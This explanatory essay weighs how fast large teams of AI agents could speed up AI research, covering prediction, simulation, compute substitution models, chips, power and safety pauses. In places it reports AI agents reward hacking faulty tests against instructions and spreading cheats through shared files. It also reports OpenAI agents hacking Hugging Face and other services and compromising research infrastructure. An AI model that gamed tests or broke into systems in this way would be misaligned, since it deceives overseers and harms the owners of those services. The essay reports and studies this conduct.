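AI researchers have run into the same problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the Claude agents' best method from the weak-to-strong project produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. Anthropic tried only one method and scored it simply, so this is weak evidence that the agents' ideas generally fail at scale. In a later project, Claude worked directly on an early version of the much larger Opus 4.8. According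 to Anthropic, it tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours and closed 65 percent of the model's safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The trials were short enough that Claude didn't need a small model as a substitute.

These results all concern training a single model. Extrapolating from small agent teams is harder, because one team design can peak at four or eight agents while another keeps improving up to 128. A curve fitted to teams of up to ten is therefore weak evidence of how a thousand agents would perform, especially if the designer plans to change how they communicate.

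### Predicting results without running anything

Predicting an experiment's result takes minutes, however long the experiment itself would take. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately language models can do this, using pairs of research ideas from published papers. The task was to predict which idea in each pair did better on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool for finding related papers was right on 77 percent of 1,585 newer pairs, while models without the special training did no better than guessing.

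On 45 pairs about language processing, the system got 64.4 percent right. Groups of five human experts, deciding by majority vote, got 48.9 percent, about the same as chance. The difference is seven answers (29 against 22), so its size is uncertain. The system also got 63.6 percent right on unpublished ideas, which it couldn't have read about.

General-purpose models have since improved at related tasks. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), two models without special training picked the better of two machine learning solutions 59 and 61.5 percent of the time. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues asked newer models to predict how much each of 269 changes would affect a score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly 82 percent of the time. Its R² was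 0.49, meaning its predictions and the real results shared about half their variation.

Bansal and colleagues explain how much an R² of 0.49 helps someone choosing among many ideas. If results follow a bell curve, the idea that the model ranks highest has on average √0.49, or 70 percent, of the best idea's advantage over an average one. The best of 20 ideas is typically about 1.9 standard deviations above average, so the model's top choice should be about 1.3 above. Without predictions, a designer would have to test six or seven of the ideas and keep the best to do as well, so a single real trial of the model's top choice could replace about six.

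This estimate is probably too optimistic for a large coordinated system. The experiments used fairly simple competition tasks, and even on those, Opus 5.5's R² ranged from 0.39 to 0.94. In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would worsen the score, which may have made the direction of the effect easier to guess. Every model underestimated large effects, so a designer relying on these models might pass over an unusually good idea.

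Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the results of earlier ones. Because the same experiment gives different scores when researchers repeat it, even a superintelligent predictor would make some error. The latest models have closed about half the gap between that unavoidable error and the error from simply guessing that the next score will equal the last one. If the current trend continues, models will close 90 percent of the gap by October 2030.

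Models can reduce the need for trials without predicting this well. In the main TasteVal test, a model or a human expert proposed experiments, and a separate agent carried them out. Opus 5.5 still had to learn from experiments, but the best human attempt needed about 2.3 times as much computing time to reach the same score (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37 times).

Predictions are much less accurate in the natural sciences. In *SciPredict* (2026), leading models predicted between 14 and 26 percent of experimental outcomes correctly, and human experts about 20 percent. But the experts could often tell which outcomes they could predict. They were right on 80 percent of the questions they considered most predictable and 5 percent of those they considered least predictable. The models' confidence didn't indicate their accuracy, so a designer using them wouldn't know which trials to skip.

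### Simulated users and environments

Simulated environments work best where somebody has written down the rules. If a bank's developers build an imitation card network that follows the published message format, it will catch a badly formed payment request in seconds. They can also simulate a power failure or a million purchases in an hour without risking anyone's money.

No published format describes how customers behave. The closest thing to a test of simulated customers comes from A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different users and measures which works better. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 people with at least two years' experience of running such tests tried to predict the results of 50 of them. They were right 48.5 percent of the time. Taking a majority vote didn't help, because they mostly made the same mistakes, and their combined answers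 held only about as much information as those of two independent experts.

The AI models in the paper had the same problem, and their 16 votes were also worth about two. The models' votes and the experts' votes seemed to reflect the same mistaken theory of what users like. A bank that simulated 10,000 customers with copies of one model could therefore get the same wrong opinion 10,000 times. The paper's AI judge did better when it answered only half of the questions, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such a judge might save the bank a few tests, but the bank would still have to test most of its ideas on real customers.

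### Simulating a population of agents

Agents seem easier to simulate than customers, since the company already has exact copies of them. But an exact simulation needs about as much computing power as the real system, because the simulator has to run the model on a colleague's message to find out how an agent will respond. If 1,000 agents take 500 steps each, the simulation needs half a million steps, just like the real project. It can use fake accounts, which makes mistakes harmless, and it doesn't have to wait for outsiders to reply, but the agents' own work takes about as long.

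A cheaper simulation has to leave something out. One option is to replace each agent with a simple formula, as physicists do with the atoms in a magnet. Suppose agents repeatedly choose between A and B after seeing what the others chose. A standard formula for this is

chance of choosing A = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm + h))

m runs from −1, when all the other agents have chosen B, to 1, when they have all chosen A. β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and h is the agent's own bias. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. If β is 1.5, the agent has no bias and three quarters of the others have chosen A, then m is 0.5 and the agent has about an 82 percent chance of choosing A. A laptop can simulate a million such agents.

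Formulas like this work well for simple choices. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that the same type of curve fits groups of 20 to 500 agents. But the pull towards the majority tended to stay the same or grow with group size while the bias shrank, so values measured in a small group would be somewhat wrong for a large one. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), agents played a simple coordination game, and a similar formula predicted the outcome once the group was large enough. Below that size, the outcome depended on the number of agents in ways that differed between models.

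Agents building software read each other's code, notes and test results, and a small detail in any of these can change what they do. This is much more complex than choosing between A and B, and *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much a simpler test can miss.

Vaid gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions told the agents not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Among agents working alone, 7 percent cheated, for example by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected. Other agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. Among those who saw a cheat there that the system had accepted, 94 percent cheated too. A company that had tested its agents only one at a time would have badly misjudged how they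 behaved in a team.

Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. After three more rounds, the overall rate had risen from 11 to 30 percent. When honest agents gave warnings, it reached only 12 percent.

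The number of agents mattered less than what they could read. In teams of 256 with an empty file, only 2 of 159 agents cheated. But one sentence in the instructions, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, led 30 of 68 agents to cheat while working alone. The designer could therefore have discovered most of the problem with a small test, using one agent and a file containing a planted cheat. However, it would have needed to suspect that accepted cheats were the danger, because a simulation built without that suspicion would probably have left them out.

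Using a cheaper model in the simulation could be just as misleading. After seeing one accepted cheat, 96 percent of agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated, compared with 58 percent of those built on GPT-5.6 Terra. Agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where they could see an accepted cheat. A company that rehearsed with Claude and then ran the project with Luna would have had no warning of the cheating.

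Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary projects. But cheating has also spread without anyone planting it. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. One agent found a way to exploit the scoring system, and the trick spread through a shared library and later through direct messages. Some agents adopted it under competitive pressure, and others reported it.

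### Skills that need practice in the world

A system also has to be good at the job its owners built it for. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI can't learn most of the skills this requires inside a data centre, even after it has automated AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

Reed argues that AI models get good at what they can practise. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work step by step. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A better learning method wouldn't solve the problem, because there is almost nothing to learn from. Even if researchers invented a method for learning on the job, they would still need a wide range of real problems to test it on.

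Reed thinks simulation can't supply the missing practice, for two reasons. First, a simulator needs a way to judge success, and AI researchers can't build a reliable judge for a job they don't yet understand. As a warning, he cites evidence that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software changes that automatic graders accept on a popular coding benchmark. Second, he draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that what customers want becomes known only when they make choices in a real market. Until a product exists, that information doesn't exist either, so no one can simulate it, however intelligent they are.

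The A/B tests fit this argument, since neither experts nor models could tell which page users would prefer. But Reed admits that part of his case is a guess, and he may be too quick to dismiss partial substitutes. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four of their research tasks without telling the models how the work would be scored, so the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0's efficiency compared with the human experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, which suggests that its tests were a poor replacement for the real score but still useful. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only four tasks.

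Reed expects the practice to come from using AI throughout the economy, which he thinks will be slow. It might be faster than he suggests where results come quickly, because one model can work for thousands of companies at once and learn from all of them, if they agree to share their data. But a thousand six-month projects run at the same time would still take six months to show which had succeeded.

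### Where feedback is fast

Reed treats coding as an exception because a program's text is the work itself and a computer can run it. This gives his opponents a strong reply, since a large coordinated AI system consists mostly of software and its designer first needs skill in AI research. Chan and colleagues point out that agents doing AI research can make a change, see the result quickly and keep whatever speeds up their own progress. They expect fields such as biology to depend more on slow and expensive feedback from the real world. They are also unsure whether cheap experiments can show what works at the largest scales.

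AI can also build better simulators. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict from a machine learning program's code what it would print, including error messages and the final score. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9 percent of new programs, compared with 41.1 percent for the best of the much larger models tested. It also gives a confidence score, which addresses the weakness that *SciPredict* found. A research agent can accept confident predictions and run the program when confidence is low. Agents using the simulator got results up to 22.1 percent better within the same 12 hours and spent less of that time running programs.

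The simulator learned from about 497,000 programs that agents had already run, or roughly 29,000 for each of its 17 tasks, and was tested on new programs for the same tasks. This approach suits work in which agents make thousands of short attempts, because every attempt provides training data. A company that wanted to simulate whole thousand-agent projects would have very few finished ones to learn from. It might do better to simulate smaller events that happen many times in every project, such as one agent handing a job to another. The simulator would still have to include whatever the agents can read, or it would miss the kind of spread that Vaid found.

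Simulation can't replace slow steps that produce something the finished system needs. In the 12-month example, the 4 months outside engineering include training runs as well as trials. A simulated training run predicts how good the model will be but doesn't produce the model. If the final run takes two months, good simulation can spare the company a failed first attempt, but the successful run will still take two months.

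## Computing power for experiments

A company can't simulate its final training run, but it can run smaller experiments beforehand to decide what to train. Researchers can rarely tell from theory alone whether a new training method will help. Good judgement helps them rule out some methods, but they still have to train a model with each of the rest and compare the results.

Suppose a company needs 300 experiments before the final run, and each occupies 1 percent of its research chips for ten days. It can run 100 at a time, so the experiments take 30 days. With ten times as many agents, it might write the code for all 300 in an afternoon and still wait 30 days for the results. The agents also need chips, and if the company moves half of its research chips to running them, the experiments take 60 days.

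### Where the research compute goes

The training runs that produce released models use less than half of research computing power. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, are 12.3 and 22.6 percent. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video models and drops to about 12 percent without them. The rest of the companies' spending went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

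The OpenAI figure combines press reports of the company's spending with Epoch AI's estimates of what each model cost to train. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 gives about $346 million, compared with the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing that year. About $1 billion of the $5 billion depends on a guess about OpenAI's accounting. Without it, the share for final runs would still be small, at about 12 percent.

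These are shares of spending. Experiments account for a smaller share of the actual calculations, because they tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Chips sit idle between experiments, after failed jobs and while somebody looks for a bug. Agents could therefore run more experiments on the same chips by keeping them busy.

Research also competes with customers for chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between research and serving customers in 2025. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing that year and $2.7 billion on serving its models, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that less than a third of that went to serving customers.

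None of these figures separates the computing power used for experiments from that used by the agents that do research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found almost no public data on that split. It does cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, so agents may still use much less compute than experiments do, but the amount is no longer negligible.

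### How far labour can replace computing power

Economists use a production function to describe how much output a combination of inputs yields. The usual one in this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which means that the ease of replacing one input with the other is the same at every scale. With equal weights, it is

progress = (½ × K^q + ½ × L^q)^(1/q)

K is experimental compute, L is research labour, whether human or AI, and progress is the pace at which AI algorithms improve. All three are set to 1 today. The exponent q determines how well compute and labour can substitute for each other.

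If K stays at 1 and q is −1, the formula becomes 1/(½ + ½/L), which is Amdahl's law with half the work sped up. Progress at most doubles, however large L gets. For any negative q, the ceiling is 2^(−1/q), which is about 5.7 when q is −0.4. As q approaches 0, the formula approaches the square root of K × L, known as the Cobb-Douglas case. Progress then has no ceiling, and 100 times the labour gives 10 times the progress.

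| Exponent q | Elasticity of substitution | Progress with 100 times the labour | Progress with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 31.6 | none |

Chan and colleagues' estimate implies roughly a thousandfold increase in labour. At −0.4, going from 100 to 1,000 times the labour raises progress only from 3.9 to 4.9.

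The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − q), is the percentage by which a company increases its computing power per researcher when chips become 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers. If the elasticity is below 1, computing power and researchers are complements, and the scarcer one holds back progress. They are substitutes if it is above 1, and a company can then make up for a shortage of one by using more of the other.

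These results also depend on the weight given to computing power. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts that weight nearer two thirds at OpenAI, based on computing power's estimated share of research spending. With that weight, the ceiling at −0.4 falls from 5.7 to 2.8, and in the Cobb-Douglas case 100 times the labour gives only 4.6 times the progress. The estimate assumes that markets are competitive and that the company divides its budget well, which are strong assumptions for an industry growing this fast.

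Holding experimental compute (K) fixed isolates the effect of labour, but companies keep buying more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. In the formula, the ceiling is proportional to K, so quadrupling experimental compute quadruples the ceiling.

### Two readings of the same ten years

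Much therefore depends on q, and nobody has measured it well for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data contained 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Their method uses the fact that computing power became much cheaper over the decade relative to researchers' pay. If computing power can replace researchers' work, companies should have responded by buying far more of it per researcher. If each researcher instead needs a fixed amount, the ratio of computing power to researchers should hardly have changed.

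When Whitfill and Wu measured the experimental input as raw computing power, they got an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, halving the relative price of computing power leads a company to use six times as much of it per researcher, and so to spend three times as much on it relative to salaries. Labour and computing power would then be good substitutes, and a fixed supply of computing power would not cap what extra AI researchers could achieve.

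They also tried counting near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the company's largest training runs. Suppose a company has ten times as many chips as before, but its largest model also needs ten times as much computing power to train. The company can run no more near-frontier experiments than before, and each one costs more unless chips have become ten times cheaper. Over the decade, these experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

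This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, the ceiling is 1, so even an unlimited number of AI researchers wouldn't speed up progress unless the company could also run more near-frontier experiments.

Choosing between the two is hard because cheaper chips and bigger models arrived together. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Their estimates would still hold if the true ratio was different but constant. If it changed over time, both could be wrong. The near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they wanted to study the scarcity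 of those experiments.

The near-frontier version explains 98 percent of the variation in the data, compared with 86 percent for raw computing power. The closer fit is only weak evidence in its favor, because defining research compute as a third of training compute puts the same quantity on both sides of the equation, which makes a close fit easy to get.

Whitfill and Wu offer a better argument for the near-frontier version. If raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, but doing so changes it enormously. Both versions may still be wrong, because the headcounts include staff who do no research and many of the wage figures come from job postings and similar sources. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

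Both estimates depend on how small an experiment can be and still give the right answer. Small runs understate the advantage of some methods, such as the transformer. But if researchers could extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they could run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu treat the ability to extrapolate as constant. An AI system that was better at it than people would in effect have more experimental compute without any new chips.

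### The case for a weaker bottleneck

Tom Davidson thinks AI could get much more research out of a fixed stock of chips by choosing better experiments, running them at a smaller scale, stopping unpromising ones early and making the code more efficient. He makes this case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note.

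These savings multiply. In the example of the 300 experiments, suppose better choices halve the number to 150, each experiment needs half as many chips, and more efficient code cuts its running time from ten days to five. Each experiment now uses 0.5 percent of the chips, so all 150 can run at once, and the wait drops from 30 days to 5. More chips wouldn't shorten it further, because the wait is already only as long as a single experiment. If some experiments depend on the results of others, they have to run in several rounds of five days.

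There is some evidence for such savings. Jaffe and Sherburn roughly estimate that Claude's choice of experiments cut computing time to less than half of what the best human attempt needed. Anthropic's speed test suggests that improving code can also save computing time, though real training programs have less waste to remove. Cutting computing time to a half or a quarter seems quite believable on this evidence, but a hundredfold saving would need much more support.

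Even if all this is right, progress could slow once AI has made experiments as efficient as they can be, because later discoveries may each take more experiments after the easy discoveries have been made. This matters a lot for whether progress keeps accelerating, but less for a company that wants to finish one system quickly, since a one-time saving is enough for that.

Davidson also argues that economists' estimates of q, which he says range from about −1.2 to −0.15 (about −0.4 for US manufacturing), are a poor guide to AI research. The estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while the AI forecasts involve factors of thousands or more. They also tend to cover short periods. Over longer periods, companies reorganise their work around whatever has become plentiful, and the estimates move closer to 0. AI researchers might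 reorganise in days or weeks.

The estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers to a factory, not the effect of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but at a value of −0.4, even unlimited labour of any quality could speed up progress by at most 5.7 times, so anyone who accepts the survey's median has to reject −0.4.

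From such considerations, Davidson concludes that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 fairly unlikely, which puts q between −0.2 and 0. This range is an informed judgement, based on thinking through what superhuman researchers could do and talking to people in the field, not on measurement. With 1,000 times the labour, a q of −0.2 gives about 10 times the progress and a q of 0 gives about 32 times, so this narrow-looking range leaves the result uncertain by a factor of about three.

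He replies that the near-frontier argument would also rule out progress that has already happened. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good argument against the extreme case, in which extra labour achieves nothing. It is weaker against a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and may have made up for the decline in experiments. The leading companies' budgets also rose so quickly that the number of near-frontier experiments they could run may not have fallen as much as the world total.

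Some improvements don't require training a model. AIDE², for example, rewrote only a research agent's harness. Davidson argues that progress needs only one route that isn't short of computing power. Improving the harness helps the builder of a large coordinated system more than the developer of a new model, because much of the system is harness. But testing a harness for a thousand agents still means running a thousand agents, which uses a lot of inference compute.

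Despite these arguments, Davidson gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that there will ever be a year in which better software, without new hardware, improves AI as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute would. He expects a compute bottleneck to have little effect early on and possibly a large one later.

### A convenient starting point

Critics' more basic objection to the CES argument is that setting both inputs to 1 today, with equal weights, assumes that labour and computing power happen to matter equally to companies now.

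If a company had all of OpenAI's chips but only one, rather slow researcher, the formula could be applied to it with his labour set to 1, equal weights and −0.4. It would then imply that no number of colleagues, however brilliant, could make the company more than 5.7 times faster. OpenAI's actual staff surely outperform him by more than that. Using different weights for his company would avoid this absurd result, but then we need a reason to think that equal weights are right for today's companies.

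Companies' past spending is also evidence against a strongly negative exponent. Suppose the two inputs mattered equally at some point and computing power per researcher then grew 10,000-fold. At −0.4, another 1 percent of computing power would now add only about 0.02 percent to progress. A company in that position would stop buying chips for research and hire people instead, but the leading companies spend billions more on chips every year.

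Both points have decent replies. Companies pay very high salaries to top researchers, and those researchers ask for more chips, which suggests that both inputs are still useful and makes roughly equal weights a reasonable guess for the present. The historical objection is also much weaker if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments, because larger models used up much of the extra computing power. The critics have therefore made a strongly negative exponent hard to believe for raw computing power, but not for near-frontier experiments.

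### What a direct experiment would look like

Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and measure how much each team achieves. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the historical data, which is that prices, model sizes and staff numbers changed together. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI agents in place of people, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

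The managers' answers would help in estimating the weights but would be of little use for estimating q. With equal weights and fixed computing power, doubling the labour multiplies progress by 1.33 if q is −1, 1.38 if it is −0.4 and 1.41 if it is 0, and no manager can guess that precisely. With 100 times the labour, the same three values of q give 2.0, 3.9 and 10, differences large enough to detect even in a noisy experiment. A company can multiply its agents by 100, which it can't easily do with a human team.

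Trammell's proposed test of group size could also vary the compute budget. Teams of 1, 10 and 100 agents would each be tested with small, medium and large budgets for experiments. If the team of 100 does no better than the team of 10 on a small budget but does better on a large one, a shortage of computing power was limiting it. If it does no better on any budget, the likelier problem is coordination, or a task that doesn't offer 100 agents enough to do. The agents' inference compute would need a separate budget, since otherwise larger teams would have fewer chips left for experiments.

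Such a test would measure progress on small models. Ho and Whitfill also propose randomly assigned compute budgets, and they want to check separately whether methods discovered in small runs still work in large ones. A complete check requires a training run at the scale of the largest models, which only a few companies can afford.

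## Chips, safety checks and adoption after the design is finished

Suppose a company has chosen and tested a design for a system of 10,000 agents. It still needs enough chips to run the system, approval from its safety staff, and people to start using it. In the 12-month example, most of this falls in the 4 months that faster engineering doesn't shorten.

### What 10,000 agents would need

The published costs of three earlier projects give a rough price for one agent working around the clock for a day. The table assumes that every agent in the first two projects worked without a break from start to finish.

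| Project | Agent time | Cost | One agent per day | 10,000 agents per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 agents for 14 days | $20,000 | $89 | $0.9 million |
| Bun port | 64 agents for 11 days | $165,000 | $234 | $2.3 million |
| Weak-to-strong research | 800 hours in total | $18,000 | $540 | $5.4 million |

The first two prices are probably too low, because 64 was the peak number of agents on the Bun port and some agents in both projects will have been idle at times. The third price may include the cost of the experiments.

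At these prices, running the 10,000 agents for 30 days would cost $27 million to $162 million. Anthropic's computing bill averaged nearly $1.5 billion per 30 days in the first half of 2026, so the system would add 2 to 11 percent to a bill that size. A company running its own model would pay less, since public prices presumably include a profit margin.

Hardware tests provide a second estimate. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that Nvidia's GB300 chip, running the large open-weight model Kimi K2.5, processed 11,862 tokens per second per kilowatt of rated power at its most efficient setting. The test used about 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output.

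If each agent writes an average of 25 tokens per second, including pauses, and reads eight tokens for every one it writes, it processes 225 tokens per second. 10,000 agents would then process 2.25 million tokens per second. At 11,862 tokens per second per kilowatt, that requires about 190 kilowatts, or 136 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each.

A real system would need more, because the best models may be larger than Kimi, agents often read much longer inputs, and cooling and networks also use power. Multiplying the estimate by ten to allow for this gives about 2 megawatts and 1,400 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, the top of the range that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5, those chips would cost about $100,000 a day. That is far below the estimates from public prices, so either the developers' margins are large or the tenfold allowance is still too small.

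Running agents faster takes much more power and many more chips. At the GB300's top speed in the test, 182 tokens per second for each user, it processed 120 tokens per second per kilowatt, about 1 percent of its best figure. Running 10,000 agents at that speed would take 137 megawatts and 98,000 chips, even without the allowance. A company might still accept this to shorten the critical path.

OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, would need about 2.4 megawatts for the same work. But OpenAI tested its own product, and the comparison uses the GB300 at the least efficient extreme of its range.

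Even the 137 megawatts would fit in one large data centre. Quartz (2026) reports that five sites of at least 1,000 megawatts each should come online in 2026. A leading AI company could therefore run the finished system by moving chips from other work.

### Buildings and power

A company with no chips to spare would wait much longer. The sites Epoch AI has tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt. The shortest time is xAI's projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes the largest sites as going from empty land to operation in under two years.

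Most developers can't get power that quickly. Lovely (2026) writes in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* that building the shell takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets, and cites a national average wait of four years for power. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* that grid connections and new transmission lines can each take years. Equipment is also scarce. In *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*, Global Data Center Hub (2026) cites a survey in which large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, to arrive.

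Many announced projects will therefore be late. According to the data company SynMax, developers of nearly 600 projects once said they would bring more than 30 gigawatts online in 2026, but now around 200 projects are likely to deliver about 10 gigawatts. Patrizio (2026) reports in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that up to half of the year's planned capacity could be delayed.

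A superintelligent planner could save some of this time. It could find sites with spare power, draft permit applications overnight and schedule the builders better. It could also pay another customer for an earlier place in the queue for electrical transformers. That would help its own company but wouldn't increase the total supply, which depends on factories and trained workers.

Companies can also order power equipment before they know what they will need. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines roughly two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity, according to Global Data Center Hub. If an AI company orders this early, most of the wait is over before the design project starts and doesn't count towards the project's engineering time. The finished system then waits for power only if it needs more than the company already has or has on order.

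### New chips

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, says design work on OpenAI's Jalapeño AI chip began in mid-2024 and puts tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, about 16 months after the first hiring. OpenAI's figure is nine months. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that OpenAI counts from a later point, when the first code describing the chip's circuits was written. Tom's Hardware calls nine months extremely fast for a chip of this kind.

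OpenAI planned to start installing the chip in its data centres by the end of 2026, roughly 14 months after tape-out. First use would therefore come about 30 months after the project began, with large-scale use later. AI helped during the nine months by trying out designs and speeding up measurement and checking. If it had cut those nine months to one, the project would have taken about 22 months instead of 30.

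In November 2026, OpenAI reported gains of up to 14 percent in power, performance and area from applying the same approach to hardware from the chip company AMD. A smaller circuit area leaves room for more computing on the same chip. OpenAI also had its models improve processor cores based on RISC-V, an open standard.

This work shortens the design stage or produces a better design in the same time, but it doesn't shorten manufacturing or the tests that follow. In August, OpenAI was still checking that Jalapeño was ready for production and improving its software. Better circuits could still ease the power shortage. If a whole chip used 14 percent less power, the same grid connection could run about 16 percent more chips, once a factory had made them. Improving only some of the circuits would save less.

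Some production delays begin as design problems, which a better designer might avoid. One example is AMD's Helios, a full rack of AI chips sold as one unit. SemiAnalysis blames its slow start in production partly on weak circuits for sending data between chips, which forced AMD to add more than 550 signal-repairing chips to each rack. SemiAnalysis also criticises Helios for using cables where a rival product no longer does.

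Better software can improve the performance of chips already in use, without new manufacturing. For selected parts of one model, AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster on the Jalapeño chip than programs written by human experts. With AI's help, OpenAI's engineers got three models that weren't in the original plan running well on the chip within two months.

### OpenAI's pause in training

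Safety problems can stop work even when the chips are ready. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and hacked four other services, which Fortune (2026) says OpenAI did not name. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that provides isolated environments for running code during training. It later restored the service with many more restrictions.

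For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The computing power used for this training fell sharply while teams changed their software to fit the new rules. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the reinforcement learning on Astra-class models was for testing the new safety measures.

On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra further, allowing it to run only in research environments with stronger security, because early evidence suggested that the model might have "critical" hacking abilities under the company's safety policy. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2 percent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the decrease.

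These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total chip use fell by only about 2 percent after the second restriction. But training an older model doesn't finish Astra, so the work that needed Astra was still delayed. The figures also don't show how useful the substitute work was.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". The delays went beyond a two-week pause. On August 18, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure environments.

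A delay of fixed length matters more as the rest of a project gets faster. A two-week delay adds about 4 percent to a 12-month project and nearly 50 percent to a one-month project. To keep the one-month schedule, a company would have to finish its safety work before the project begins or do it alongside the engineering.

Safeguards also slow the system once it is running. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. On a fixed number of chips, a company that could run 10,000 agents without monitoring could run about 8,300 with it. The most serious alerts go to human teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. If each agent set off one such alert a year, a system of 10,000 would produce about 27 a day.

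AI could take over much of this work. OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and is developing automated attacks to test its own defences continuously. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after its second restriction on the model, so the restrictions didn't keep Astra off the market for months.

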